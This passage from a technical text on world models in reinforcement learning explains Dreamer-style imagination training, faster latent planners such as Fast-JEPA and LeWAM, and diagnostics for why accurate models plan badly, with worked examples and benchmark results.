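Some of the tasks have since become too easy to distinguish between good methods. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes the DMControl benchmark, the source of 39 of the 104 tasks, as saturated, and tests its agent on simulated humanoids that have to climb stairs and clear hurdles.

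### Training a policy in imagination

A Dreamer agent acts using a policy network, called the actor, which takes the current latent state and outputs an action without searching. Dreamer uses its model to train the actor, and a second network, the critic, learns the value function. MuZero, by contrast, searches inside its model before every move.

Training starts from latent states the agent inferred from recorded experience. From each one, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues keep the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so the actor can't make its task easier by altering the predictions. Because no step requires an image, DreamerV2 can run 2,500 of these rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor.

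Fifteen steps is a short time compared with most tasks. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. The critic has to account for everything after the rollout ends, and the agent combines its estimates with the predicted rewards in a quantity called the λ-return:

R_t = r_t + γ((1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}).

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next state, and λ sets the balance between them. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which adapts Dreamer to fly small drones, uses this form with an extra factor that removes future rewards after an episode ends.

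Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen on the third step of a rollout and has more work to do there. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the critic's estimates are v_2 = 0.6, v_3 = 0.7 and v_4 = 0.8, and γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The calculation runs backwards from the end, where R_4 = v_4 = 0.8:

- R_3 = 1 + 0.9(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.72
- R_2 = 0 + 0.9(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.72) ≈ 1.09
- R_1 = 0 + 0.9(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.09) ≈ 0.76

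The result is a weighted average of three estimates for the first state. Using the critic after one step gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, using it after two gives 0.57, and using it only at the end of the rollout gives 1.39. With λ = 0.5, the weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter. A higher λ relies more on the model's predicted rewards, and a lower one relies more on the critic, whose estimates are unreliable early in training.

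The critic then trains towards these returns, so its estimate for the first state moves towards 0.76. The actor learns from the gap between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic had valued the first state at 0.6, the action taken there turned out 0.16 better than expected, and training makes that action more likely. Hafner and colleagues also add a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which keeps the agent exploring. So that one bonus size works for every task, DreamerV3 divides the gap by the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. It never divides by less than 1, because that would magnify noise in tasks with hardly any rewards.

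DreamerV3 trains its policy on trajectories generated by its world model. Its critic learns from these trajectories and, with a lower weight, from recorded experience, which helps where rewards are hard to predict. Dreamer 4 also trains its policy inside its world model.

### When planning pays and when imagination does

How an agent uses a learned model to choose actions affects how much computation each decision takes, how fast the agent can react, and what it takes to give the agent a new goal.

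| | Planning alone (PlaNet, LeWorldModel) | Short plan with a value (TD-MPC2) | Imagination training (Dreamer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per decision | thousands of rollouts | about 3,000 three-step rollouts | one pass through the encoder, memory and actor |
| Extra training after the model | none | none, as values and policy train alongside | actor and critic, on many rollouts |
| New goal | change the cost | relearn the reward and value | relearn the reward, actor and critic |
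| Source of the goal | predicted rewards or a goal image | predicted rewards | predicted rewards |

Planning can be too slow for some tasks. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, a feature model that plans for robot arms, takes about 16 seconds to choose each action, and a comparable planner that generates images takes about four minutes. A 16-second delay is tolerable when an arm is picking up a cup from a table but too slow when it has to catch one. A Dreamer actor chooses an action in a single pass because the computation is done in advance, during training.

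Planning is better suited to goals that keep changing. A planner that compares predicted features with a goal image needs only a new image. If a Dreamer agent trained to reach the kitchen must go to the bathroom instead, it has to learn a new reward and then retrain its actor and critic. It can do this inside the model, without collecting more data in the house, provided that the model represents the information needed to recognize and reach the bathroom. TD-MPC2 also plans, but it adapts less easily because its Q-function was trained for the old task and would still favor actions that lead to the kitchen.

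Using a goal image removes the need for a reward model, but someone has to supply a picture of the desired result. It is easy to picture a block in a given position, while an instruction such as "be quiet" or "hurry" is hard to show in an image. Rewards can express such preferences, but the recordings must include those rewards.

A warehouse arm that makes the same movement all day is a good candidate for imagination training, while a household robot that gets a different request each time would benefit more from planning, if it can plan quickly enough.

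### Faster planning in 2026

Most recent work on speed starts from LeWorldModel. In one common configuration, its planner tries 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts the state after each block in turn.

The planner, however, only compares the last state with the goal, so *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the model to predict the state after any number of blocks in one step from the current state and the actions. This cut search time from about 33.7 seconds to 16.1 under the same test protocol. *INTACT* (2026) removes the search altogether. Alongside the world model, it learns to map the current state and a goal image straight to actions, which makes it close to a policy with a world model attached. It reached 95.61% success in simulation and, without further training, 60% on unseen scenes with a real robot.

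*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the search but makes it much smaller. A network proposes a block of actions and the model predicts the result, and this repeats until the plan is complete. The cross-entropy method then searches for better plans close to this one, in two rounds of 64 candidates, and the model predicts each candidate's end state in a single step. The original plan is kept as an option, so refinement can't produce a plan with a worse predicted result, though it may still turn out worse in practice. The whole procedure takes 133 model predictions and five runs of the proposal network, while ordinary rollouts would take 645 predictions for a search of the same size.

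Fast-JEPA succeeded in 96.5% of trials on average and took 10.9 milliseconds per plan. On the same hardware, INTACT succeeded in 95.6% and took 26.2 milliseconds, so Fast-JEPA was 2.41 times as fast. LeWorldModel succeeded in 82.4% and took 730 milliseconds. The tests used LeWorldModel's four simulated tasks (the T-shaped block, the two-jointed arm, the cube and the two rooms). Each goal was an image from 25 steps later in a recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. Zhang and colleagues trained three models per task and ran 100 trials with each on an RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor.

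The gain over INTACT is in speed, since the 0.9-point difference in success rate is about the size of the variation between training runs. The speed figures also depend on what is timed. *INTACT* reports planning about 300 times faster than the cross-entropy method, while Zhang and colleagues measured INTACT as 28 times faster than LeWorldModel.

Most of Fast-JEPA's success comes from the proposal. Executing the proposal without search succeeded 93.8% of the time, and adding a search of 128 candidates raised this to 96.3%. The same search without the proposal succeeded 68.2% of the time, so a search this small is enough only if it starts from roughly the right plan.

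Faster planning matters more when the environment changes during planning. Zhang and colleagues built DynaGoal, a set of tests in which the target or the doorway moves while the planner is still computing. Fast-JEPA succeeded in 73.8% of these trials, INTACT in 56.3% and LeWorldModel in 1.8%. With deadlines of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, including planning time, the success rates were 87.7%, 75.3% and 12.3%, respectively. Planning alone took LeWorldModel most of the time allowed under the shorter deadlines. The gap between Fast-JEPA and INTACT more likely comes from the quality of their plans than from planning time, because both finish planning within a single time step of any of the four tasks.

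*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert et al., October 2026) trains one network to predict both the next latent state and the action to take, a design known as a world-action model. The action part learns to turn random noise into plausible actions, so it can offer several plans for the same goal. In a test with two doors, it used both, whereas a version that predicted a single average action kept to one door and sometimes hit the wall. To plan, LeWAM samples candidate actions from the action part and predicts where each leads. It then adjusts the actions with five small steps of gradient descent to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal. After carrying out the first five actions, it takes a new observation and replans.

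On contact-rich tasks, where the robot has to grip, push or fit objects together, average success rose from 28.6% with LeWorldModel to 89.7%. On a task where two arms hand over an object, it rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. These tests were in simulation, with goals 25 steps ahead, a limit of 50 actions, and 50 trials for each of three random seeds. With goals 100 steps ahead, success on four tasks averaged 46.2%, ranging from 82% for moving a cube to 3.3% for a button puzzle. LeWorldModel averaged 10.9%.

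LeWAM also made 52.5 plans per second, 32.3 times as many as LeWorldModel, averaged over four tasks on the same H100 graphics processor. The comparison used LeWorldModel's full search of 300 candidates and 30 rounds, although faster planners were available by October. The timings of LeWAM and Fast-JEPA don't show which is faster, because the hardware and some of the tasks differed.

Fu and colleagues also found a flaw in the cube task's success test. The original test counts a trial as a success if the cube ends within four centimetres of its target, and with goals 25 steps ahead, a robot that does nothing passes 42.7% of the time. Adding a check on the gripper's position cut this to 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's original criteria, so the cube-task success rates in their comparison, 65% for LeWorldModel and 100% for Fast-JEPA, are less impressive than they look.

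As with Fast-JEPA, search modestly improves a good policy. LeWAM's action part reached 86.7% on four tasks without planning and 91.5% with it. Most of the gain came from pushing the T-shaped block, and the button puzzle gained less than a point. On the block-pushing task, sampling more than eight candidates or taking more than five gradient steps brought no consistent improvement.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes another model called LeWAM, published the same month. The method searches over the random noise fed into the policy, so every candidate is an action the policy could produce. The paper concludes that this kind of planning is still slow and needs a goal when the agent acts.

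Fu and colleagues also tested their LeWAM on a physical arm, in 30 trials of each of three tasks. It succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that imitates demonstrations, and 28.9% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The robot had no goal image in these trials, so LeWAM chose actions with its policy, without using its planner.

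## Why accurate models can still plan badly

A latent model trained on recordings from a house can predict the next latent state almost perfectly on held-out recordings, yet the robot using it may still clip door frames and stop in the wrong room. Training a more accurate model often doesn't help, because the held-out error covers only one step at a time, averages over whatever the recordings contain, and does not reflect how a planner or actor uses the predictions. Each of these limitations can hide a different fault, so developers need several tests.

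### Errors that grow along a rollout

Because a rollout runs on the model's own predictions, an early error affects everything after it. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at every step, and the dynamics stretch an existing error by a factor of at most L. If e_H is the error after H steps, then e_{H+1} ≤ L·e_H + ε. Starting from an exact state,

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

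When L = 1, the sum is simply εH. If a robot's model misplaces it by up to a centimetre per step, the limits in metres are:

| | 3 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| L = 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

The error limit hardly depends on L for a three-step plan, as in TD-MPC2, but it does for a 15-step Dreamer rollout. At 50 steps with L = 1.1, the limit is about the length of the house. This is the worst case, in which every error points the same way and the dynamics always stretch it by the full factor, so real rollouts usually have smaller errors.

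On open floor, two positions a centimetre apart stay about a centimetre apart, so L is close to 1. At a door frame, a robot may pass through from one position but catch the corner and swing round from the other, so L is above 1. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L above 1 as the norm for tasks with a lot of contact, which include most of what a robot arm does.

Where the model has to be accurate depends on whether L describes the environment or the learned model. If L describes the environment, the error limit ε must hold at the states the model predicts, which may be unlike any in the recordings. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) takes L from the learned model instead, so ε has to hold only at states that really occur. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already derived a multi-step bound for stochastic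 environments, where the error is a distance between probability distributions.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start many short rollouts from real recorded states, so errors have little time to grow. Their agent needed less experience than earlier model-based agents and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. The drawback is that the agent relies more on its value function, which can also be wrong.

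Another remedy is to train the model to predict several steps ahead. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) does this on the game Lunar Lander and reports lower errors than a one-step model run on its own output. Song and colleagues' model takes a block of actions and predicts a block of latent states in a single call. On simulated humanoid tasks, their agent did better on average than TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reducing compounding error, because avoiding a chain of model calls also made the policy's training more stable.

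A single call avoids compounding errors, but its own error may still be large. The model has to learn the effect of every possible action sequence, and longer blocks have far more of them. At 15 steps, the error of a direct prediction has to be below 0.32 to beat the limit for L = 1.1, and below 0.08 for L = 0.9. Where the dynamics shrink errors, *Beyond Myopic World Models* says that only experiments can show whether direct prediction helps.

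Video models have a related problem, which *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) calls exposure bias. They train on real past frames but run on frames they generated themselves. Many developers now add a random amount of noise to each past frame during training, a method called diffusion forcing, so the model learns to continue from a slightly wrong history. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method in a model of the car-football game *Rocket League*, and the model's rollouts stay coherent for far longer than its training sequences.

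### When the policy exploits the model

The bound assumes that model errors are accidental, but a planner or a policy in training searches for high predicted returns, so it tends to end up where the model overestimates them. This is called model exploitation, and the best-known example is in Ha and Schmidhuber's preprint *World Models*.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's second game, based on *Doom*, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. As with the racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play and trained an autoencoder and a recurrent network on it. This time the recurrent network also predicted whether the player would die, so they could train the controller entirely inside the model.

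In early experiments, the controller learned movements that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts, and others that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the recurrent network's memory, which gave it more to exploit than a player who sees only the screen would have.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model draws its next latent state.

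| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers that looked nearly perfect in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the model never samples a future in which a fireball forms, so the monsters don't shoot whatever the player does. That case is therefore not purely one of exploitation. More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The score of 1,092 has a standard deviation of 556, and finding the best temperature required trials in the real game.

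A developer can test any agent by comparing its predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this on Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that the agent has to swing up, over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The reversed pair may be two bad policies that no search would return, so an exploitable model does not necessarily produce bad plans. Under a relaxed definition of exploitability, the paper derives a horizon within which an agent can plan safely.

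The usual defence is to penalise uncertain predictions, as TD-MPC2 does by comparing its value networks. Here a developer trains several world models on the same recordings, a set known as an ensemble, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats their disagreement as a warning that they are extrapolating. If u(s, a) measures the disagreement about an action, the agent learns from the reduced reward

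r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Suppose the robot's short route has a predicted return of 0.70 but crosses a room that the recordings barely cover, so the disagreement adds up to 0.15. The long route has a predicted return of 0.60 and a disagreement of 0.01. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.55 and 0.59, so the robot takes the long route. With λ = 0.5 it takes the short one.

*MOPO* (2020) proves that a policy trained this way does about as well as any policy that keeps to states with low uncertainty. The proof requires the uncertainty estimate u to be at least as large as the model's true error. Disagreement within an ensemble can be smaller than that error, because models trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Even so, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty based on ensemble disagreement to train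 policies for physical robots from recordings alone.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether these penalties work for the reason their designers give. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, which removed all model error and reduced every penalty to zero. The methods then failed completely on most of the simulated robot tasks, although removing model error should have improved their performance.

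Short rollouts caused the failure. If rollouts last five steps, a state that takes at least five steps to reach from any recorded state can appear only at the end of a rollout. Training uses that state's estimated value to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the estimate itself, because no rollout continues from there. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the value estimates of earlier states. Sims and colleagues found value estimates that would have required rewards of around 100 million, although the sampled rewards stayed below 10. They conclude that the penalties had mainly been keeping agents away from these states, and propose lowering uncertain value estimates directly.

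The fault is specific to offline data, since an agent that still collects experience can visit the overrated state and correct the estimate.

### Likelihood and control

Developers usually train a model to maximise likelihood, while a planner maximises reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running figure, and let a planner use each one. Higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to go with higher reward, but the relationship broke down when they measured likelihood on data from the whole range of states.

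*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also produced a mismatch on purpose. It started from a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that such models exist, but it is weak evidence of how often normal training produces them. The scatter of reward against likelihood among the thousands of normally trained models is better evidence of that.

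A robot in a hallway might record 1,000 moves, 990 along open floor and ten through a doorway. A model that is wrong about only those ten has an error rate of 1%, but a robot that plans with it may never get through the door.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data near the best trajectory. This helped with small datasets but requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return, and uses a classifier to steer the policy away from states where the predictions look unrealistic. Training for value equivalence is another response to the same problem. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey such methods in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still consider the best way to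 learn the model unresolved.

### Whether actions leave a mark

Two different actions can lead to nearly the same latent state when the encoder records mostly background details, such as wallpaper. A planner then can't choose between them, no matter how low the model's prediction loss is.

Chen and colleagues test for this with the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix. They freeze the world model and train two probes to recover the action from a pair of consecutive latent states. One probe learns from real transitions, in which the encoder computes the second state from the image that followed. The other learns from predicted transitions, in which the world model supplies the second state. Testing each probe on both kinds of transition gives four error measurements.

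| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on real transitions | whether the encoder registers actions | whether predicted effects look like real ones |
| Probe trained on predicted transitions | whether the model's way of marking actions holds in reality | whether predictions carry the action at all |

The bottom-right error can be misleadingly low. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that never appears in real transitions.

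On OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube, prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.50 with planning success, counting lower values as better. The correlation was 0.81 for the error of a probe that recovers actions from real transitions. Also accounting for that probe's error on predictions raised this only to 0.82.

Chen and colleagues then added a loss that trains a LeWorldModel-style model to make actions recoverable from real transitions. The recovery error fell from 36.7 to 15.9, and planning success rose from 74% to 84%. Applying the loss to predicted transitions instead cut the error on those transitions from 37 to 11, but the error on real transitions fell only to 33.8, and success rose to 78%. Using both losses together did no better than using the first alone. The gain is probably more substantial than it looks, because a robot that does nothing often passes the usual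 test for this task.

The probes take three to five seconds per model once the latent states are stored, whereas testing a planner in simulation takes minutes to hours. When Chen and colleagues fitted and tested a score based on the probes on the same task, it picked the better model in 98.8% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than five points. A score fitted on LeWorldModel variants was right for only 68.5% of pairs that compared one of those variants with a DINO-WM model.

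Being able to recover actions from an encoder's representations does not guarantee good planning either. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), probes recovered actions about equally well from two encoders, but one still did worse at pushing the T-shaped block. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) finds that world-action models tend to succeed when their predicted actions and predicted states are consistent with each other. But it tests how well this consistency predicts success only on tasks where successful episodes already showed more of it, which makes a positive result more likely.

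The same kind of test works for video. The *Rocket League* study trains a probe to detect key presses in the footage, then compares the probe's precision on generated video with its precision on reconstructions of the real clip. If the ratio of the two is 1, the model shows the player's actions as clearly as the reconstruction does.

### Whether distance ranks plans correctly

LeWorldModel and similar systems score plans by their latent distance to a goal image, which can be a poor measure of progress even if the model predicts perfectly. If the goal is a white-tiled kitchen, a white-tiled bathroom may be closer in latent space than the hallway outside the kitchen door, and a planner that minimises the distance would then send the robot to the bathroom.

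Wang, Zuo and colleagues (August 2026) measure how often this happens in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they score 64 random plans by both latent distance and the real distance from the goal after running the plan in the simulator. The rank correlation between the two scores is 1 if the model orders the plans perfectly and about 0 if its order is no better than chance.

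They also derive a condition under which the order must be right. Suppose the encoder multiplies real distances by a factor between μ and L_f, and the predicted final state is off by at most ε_H. A plan that ends at distance c₁ from the goal is then certain to rank ahead of one that ends at c₂ if

μc₂ > L_f c₁ + 2ε_H.

With factors of 0.8 and 1.2 and a prediction error of 0.1, the planner is certain to rank a plan that ends 1 metre from the goal above any that ends more than 1.75 metres away. If the error grows to 0.32, as in the 15-step example, the ranking is certain only if the second plan ends more than 2.3 metres away. The planner may rank plans that are closer together than this in the wrong order.

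On Push-T, after one pass through the training data, LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.28 and succeeded in 49.3% of trials. Adding a loss for recovering the action from consecutive states raised these to 0.42 and 64.0%. Adding a second loss, for predicting the action from the current state and the goal, raised success to 92.7%, while the correlation was almost unchanged at 0.41. Linear probes recovered the state and the actions about equally well from all three models, so the differences came from how the latent space was arranged. The correlation also doesn't capture something important, since it stayed flat when the second loss raised success.

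Much of the advantage was faster learning. The model with both losses scored 98.7% on Push-T and 80.7% on the cube task, compared with 96% and 74% in LeWorldModel's published results. Each version had a single training run, and all four tasks were short simulations.

The correlation also falls as the search narrows. In the model with both losses, it was 0.54 for the random plans at the start of the cross-entropy method, 0.25 halfway through, and about zero among the final 30 plans. The planner can therefore separate poor plans from decent ones but can't pick the best decent one. This may be why longer searches often help little.

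### When conditions change

A model can pass all these tests on its training data and still fail in a house with new floors or different lighting. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model keep learning while the robot plans. After each block of actions, the robot compares the predicted latent state with the one it observes. Before replanning, it takes one gradient step to reduce the error over the five most recent transitions, changing only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. Each episode starts from the original model.

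Adaptation adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan, and it helped most where the original model was weak. On block pushing, a model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded with that shape 28.1% of the time without adaptation and 60.8% with it. A model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5% without adaptation. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, adapting the predictor's last layers raised success with a gradient-based planner from 53.3% to 66.0%, and adapting its first layers instead raised it to 78.7%.

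The gains were small when the physics changed. With a lighter agent, success rose from 77.3% to 80.0%, and with stronger damping it didn't rise at all. The frozen model already performed fairly well, perhaps because it can infer the agent's motion from the three past frames it receives. Gains were also modest when the colour of the block or its target marker changed, probably because the model uses colour to tell the two apart.

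Adaptation can't add features that the encoder never learned. It also uses only past experience, so a robot that relies on it learns that a floor is slippery only after slipping.

### Finding the cause

The tests below start with those that need only recordings and end with those that need a simulator.

1. Measure the one-step error on the episodes in which the robot failed. If it is much higher than on the held-out recordings, either conditions have changed or the policy has taken the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover. More data from those places should help, as should adapting the model during planning.

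2. Split the held-out error by situation. A low average with large errors at doorways or during contact points to objective mismatch. Give those moments more weight in training, or collect more examples of them.

3. Run the model from a recorded state through the recorded actions, up to the planning horizon. If the error grows much faster than the number of steps, it is compounding, and the remedies are shorter rollouts, multi-step training, or noise on past inputs.

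4. Train a probe to recover the action from real transitions. If it fails, the latent state barely registers what the robot does, and an added action-recovery loss may fix this. Success on predicted transitions alone is no reassurance.

5. Compare the return the agent predicts with the return it gets. A large shortfall suggests exploitation, and an uncertainty penalty may reduce it. If the predicted rewards are accurate and the value estimates are far too high, the fault is in the value function. With offline data and short rollouts, suspect states that appear only at the end of a rollout.

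6. Replace the learned model with the simulator and keep everything else. If the agent still fails, the cause is the search, the cost or the value function, and a more accurate model won't help.

7. Rank random plans by the model's cost and by their real outcome. If the rankings disagree, run the plans in the simulator, encode the final images with the model's own encoder, and rank the plans again by latent distance to the goal. If this new ranking matches the model's, the predictor is sound and the arrangement of the latent space is at fault. If it matches the real outcomes instead, the predictor is at fault.

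## Training agents inside models of games

Several of the tests for a faulty model require a simulator that matches the environment exactly. A game is its own exact simulator, which is one reason researchers have developed world models mostly on games. Games also take little computation to run. An agent learning an Atari game usually trains on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play, and a program can run many copies of the game at once. The score gives the agent a ready-made reward. People also record their play, and a recording can pair each video frame with the keys the player pressed, which is the kind of data required to train a world model.

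### One set of settings for every task

Reinforcement learning methods often need retuning for each new kind of task. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the *Nature* version of their 2023 preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues kept DreamerV3's settings fixed across eight groups of tasks. They compared DreamerV3 with methods that specialists had designed or tuned for each group. The table covers every group except the game *Minecraft*.

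| Tasks | Experience | Result for DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | beat MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| 16 games with random levels (ProcGen) | 50 million frames | beat PPG and Rainbow |
| 30 tasks in 3D mazes (DMLab) | 100 million frames | beat IMPALA and R2D2+, which had a billion |
| 26 Atari games, two hours of play each | 400,000 frames | beat IRIS, TWM and SPR, but not EfficientZero |
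| 20 simulated robots, exact readings | 1 million steps | matched DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| The same 20 robots, camera images | 1 million steps | beat DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |
| 23 small diagnostic tasks (BSuite) | varies | beat Boot DQN |

EfficientZero restarts levels early to collect more varied data, so its lead is hard to interpret. The results against TD-MPC2 conflict with those of Hansen and colleagues, who found TD-MPC2 ahead on tasks with exact readings and tied on tasks with images in their own tests. The ranking of the two agents probably depends on which tasks are chosen and who runs the test.

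DreamerV3 also beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method, in all eight groups. Hafner and colleagues gave PPO a single set of settings too, so this comparison is close to a test of learning with a model against learning without one. The two agents had equal amounts of experience but used different amounts of computation. PPO trains on each recorded step fewer times, and it ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 did at its Atari settings. Where steps take almost no time to collect, a model-free agent could use the time it saves to gather more experience.

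DreamerV3 performed better with larger models on a maze task and on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The researchers tried six sizes, and the gains continued up to the largest, at 400 million parameters. Training more often on each recorded step also helped, so a developer with little recorded experience can make up for some of the shortage with more computation. On a set of 14 tasks, performance fell much more when image reconstruction stopped shaping DreamerV3's latent state than when rewards and values did. Since reconstruction needs no rewards, this suggested that an agent could learn most of its model from plain video.

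Other agents have since overtaken DreamerV3 on some games. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reached 69.7% of the maximum reward on Craftax-classic, a reimplementation of Crafter, after a million steps. DreamerV3 reached 53.2% and human players 65.0%. The world model does not account for the whole gain, because the team first built a stronger model-free agent with a new policy network and added the world model afterwards.

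### Diamonds in *Minecraft*

*Minecraft* places the player in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better pickaxe, dig iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, which is 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second. Earlier agents that found diamonds had relied on recordings of human play or on a sequence of practice tasks that adapted to their progress.

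DreamerV3 had neither. It received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from the first log to the diamond. It also gained 0.01 points when its health rose and lost 0.01 when its health fell. An episode ended after 30 minutes or when the player died.

Hafner and colleagues did change the game, however:

- They reduced the controls to 25 actions, including single actions that craft an item without using the on-screen menu.
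- They made blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, breaking a block can mean holding the mouse button for 400 steps, and a policy that picks among 25 actions at random would do this with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.
- They gave the agent exact counts of the items it carried, along with a 64 × 64 image.
- They held the jump key down for longer, and stopped the episode from ending before the player could pick up the diamond.

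All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. The first diamond came after 30 million steps. The model-free agents in the comparison (PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA) found none, though several reached the iron pickaxe under the same simplified rules.

Finding one diamond in 1,400 hours is much easier than finding one reliably. Hafner and colleagues report in the preprint that DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Its average score was 9.1 out of 12, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. These averages are better evidence of the model's value than the diamonds because they don't depend on a rare event.

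### Dreamer 4's tokenizer and dynamics model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) set a harder test. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to learn from recordings how to get diamonds in Minecraft, without playing the game during training. A robot that can't safely practise with a half-trained policy is in a similar position. Dreamer 4 also saw only the screen and had to use the mouse and keyboard as a person does, including in the crafting menus.

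DreamerV3's RSSM is fast, but Hafner and colleagues found it hard to scale to varied, detailed video. Dreamer 4 replaces it with two transformers, the type of network used in language models. One, with 400 million parameters, compresses the video, and the other, with 1.6 billion, predicts what comes next.

The compressor, called a tokenizer, divides each 360 × 640 frame into 960 patches and reduces them to 8,192 numbers, about an eightieth of the original. A decoder rebuilds the frame from these numbers, and training penalises both errors in individual pixels and differences in overall appearance. The tokenizer is causal, meaning it processes each frame using only that frame and earlier ones, so the model can generate video one frame at a time while somebody plays. Hiding up to 90% of the patches at random during training made the generated videos more consistent in space.

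The predictor takes as input a sequence that alternates between the player's actions and the compressed frames. Each frame can draw on the previous 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. To save time, only one layer in four uses earlier frames, while the rest relate the parts of a single frame to each other. If a recording has no actions, a learned placeholder takes their place.

Dreamer 4's designers freeze the tokenizer before they train the predictor, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with their autoencoder in 2018. The task therefore doesn't affect what the tokenizer encodes, but Dreamer 4 compensates by keeping far more numbers per frame than the 32 in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing-car model.

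### From flow matching to shortcut forcing

The predictor must produce 8,192 numbers, and several futures may be possible. If it were trained with squared error alone, it would output the average of those futures. Dreamer 4 avoids this with flow matching, which turns random noise into one of the possible frames.

For training, take the latent vector x₁ of a recorded frame and a vector of random noise x₀, and mix them:

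x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁.

The signal level τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean frame. The network f receives x_τ and τ and learns, by squared error, to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the frame. To generate a frame, the model starts from fresh noise and takes K steps of size d = 1/K:

x_{τ+d} = x_τ + f(x_τ, τ)·d.

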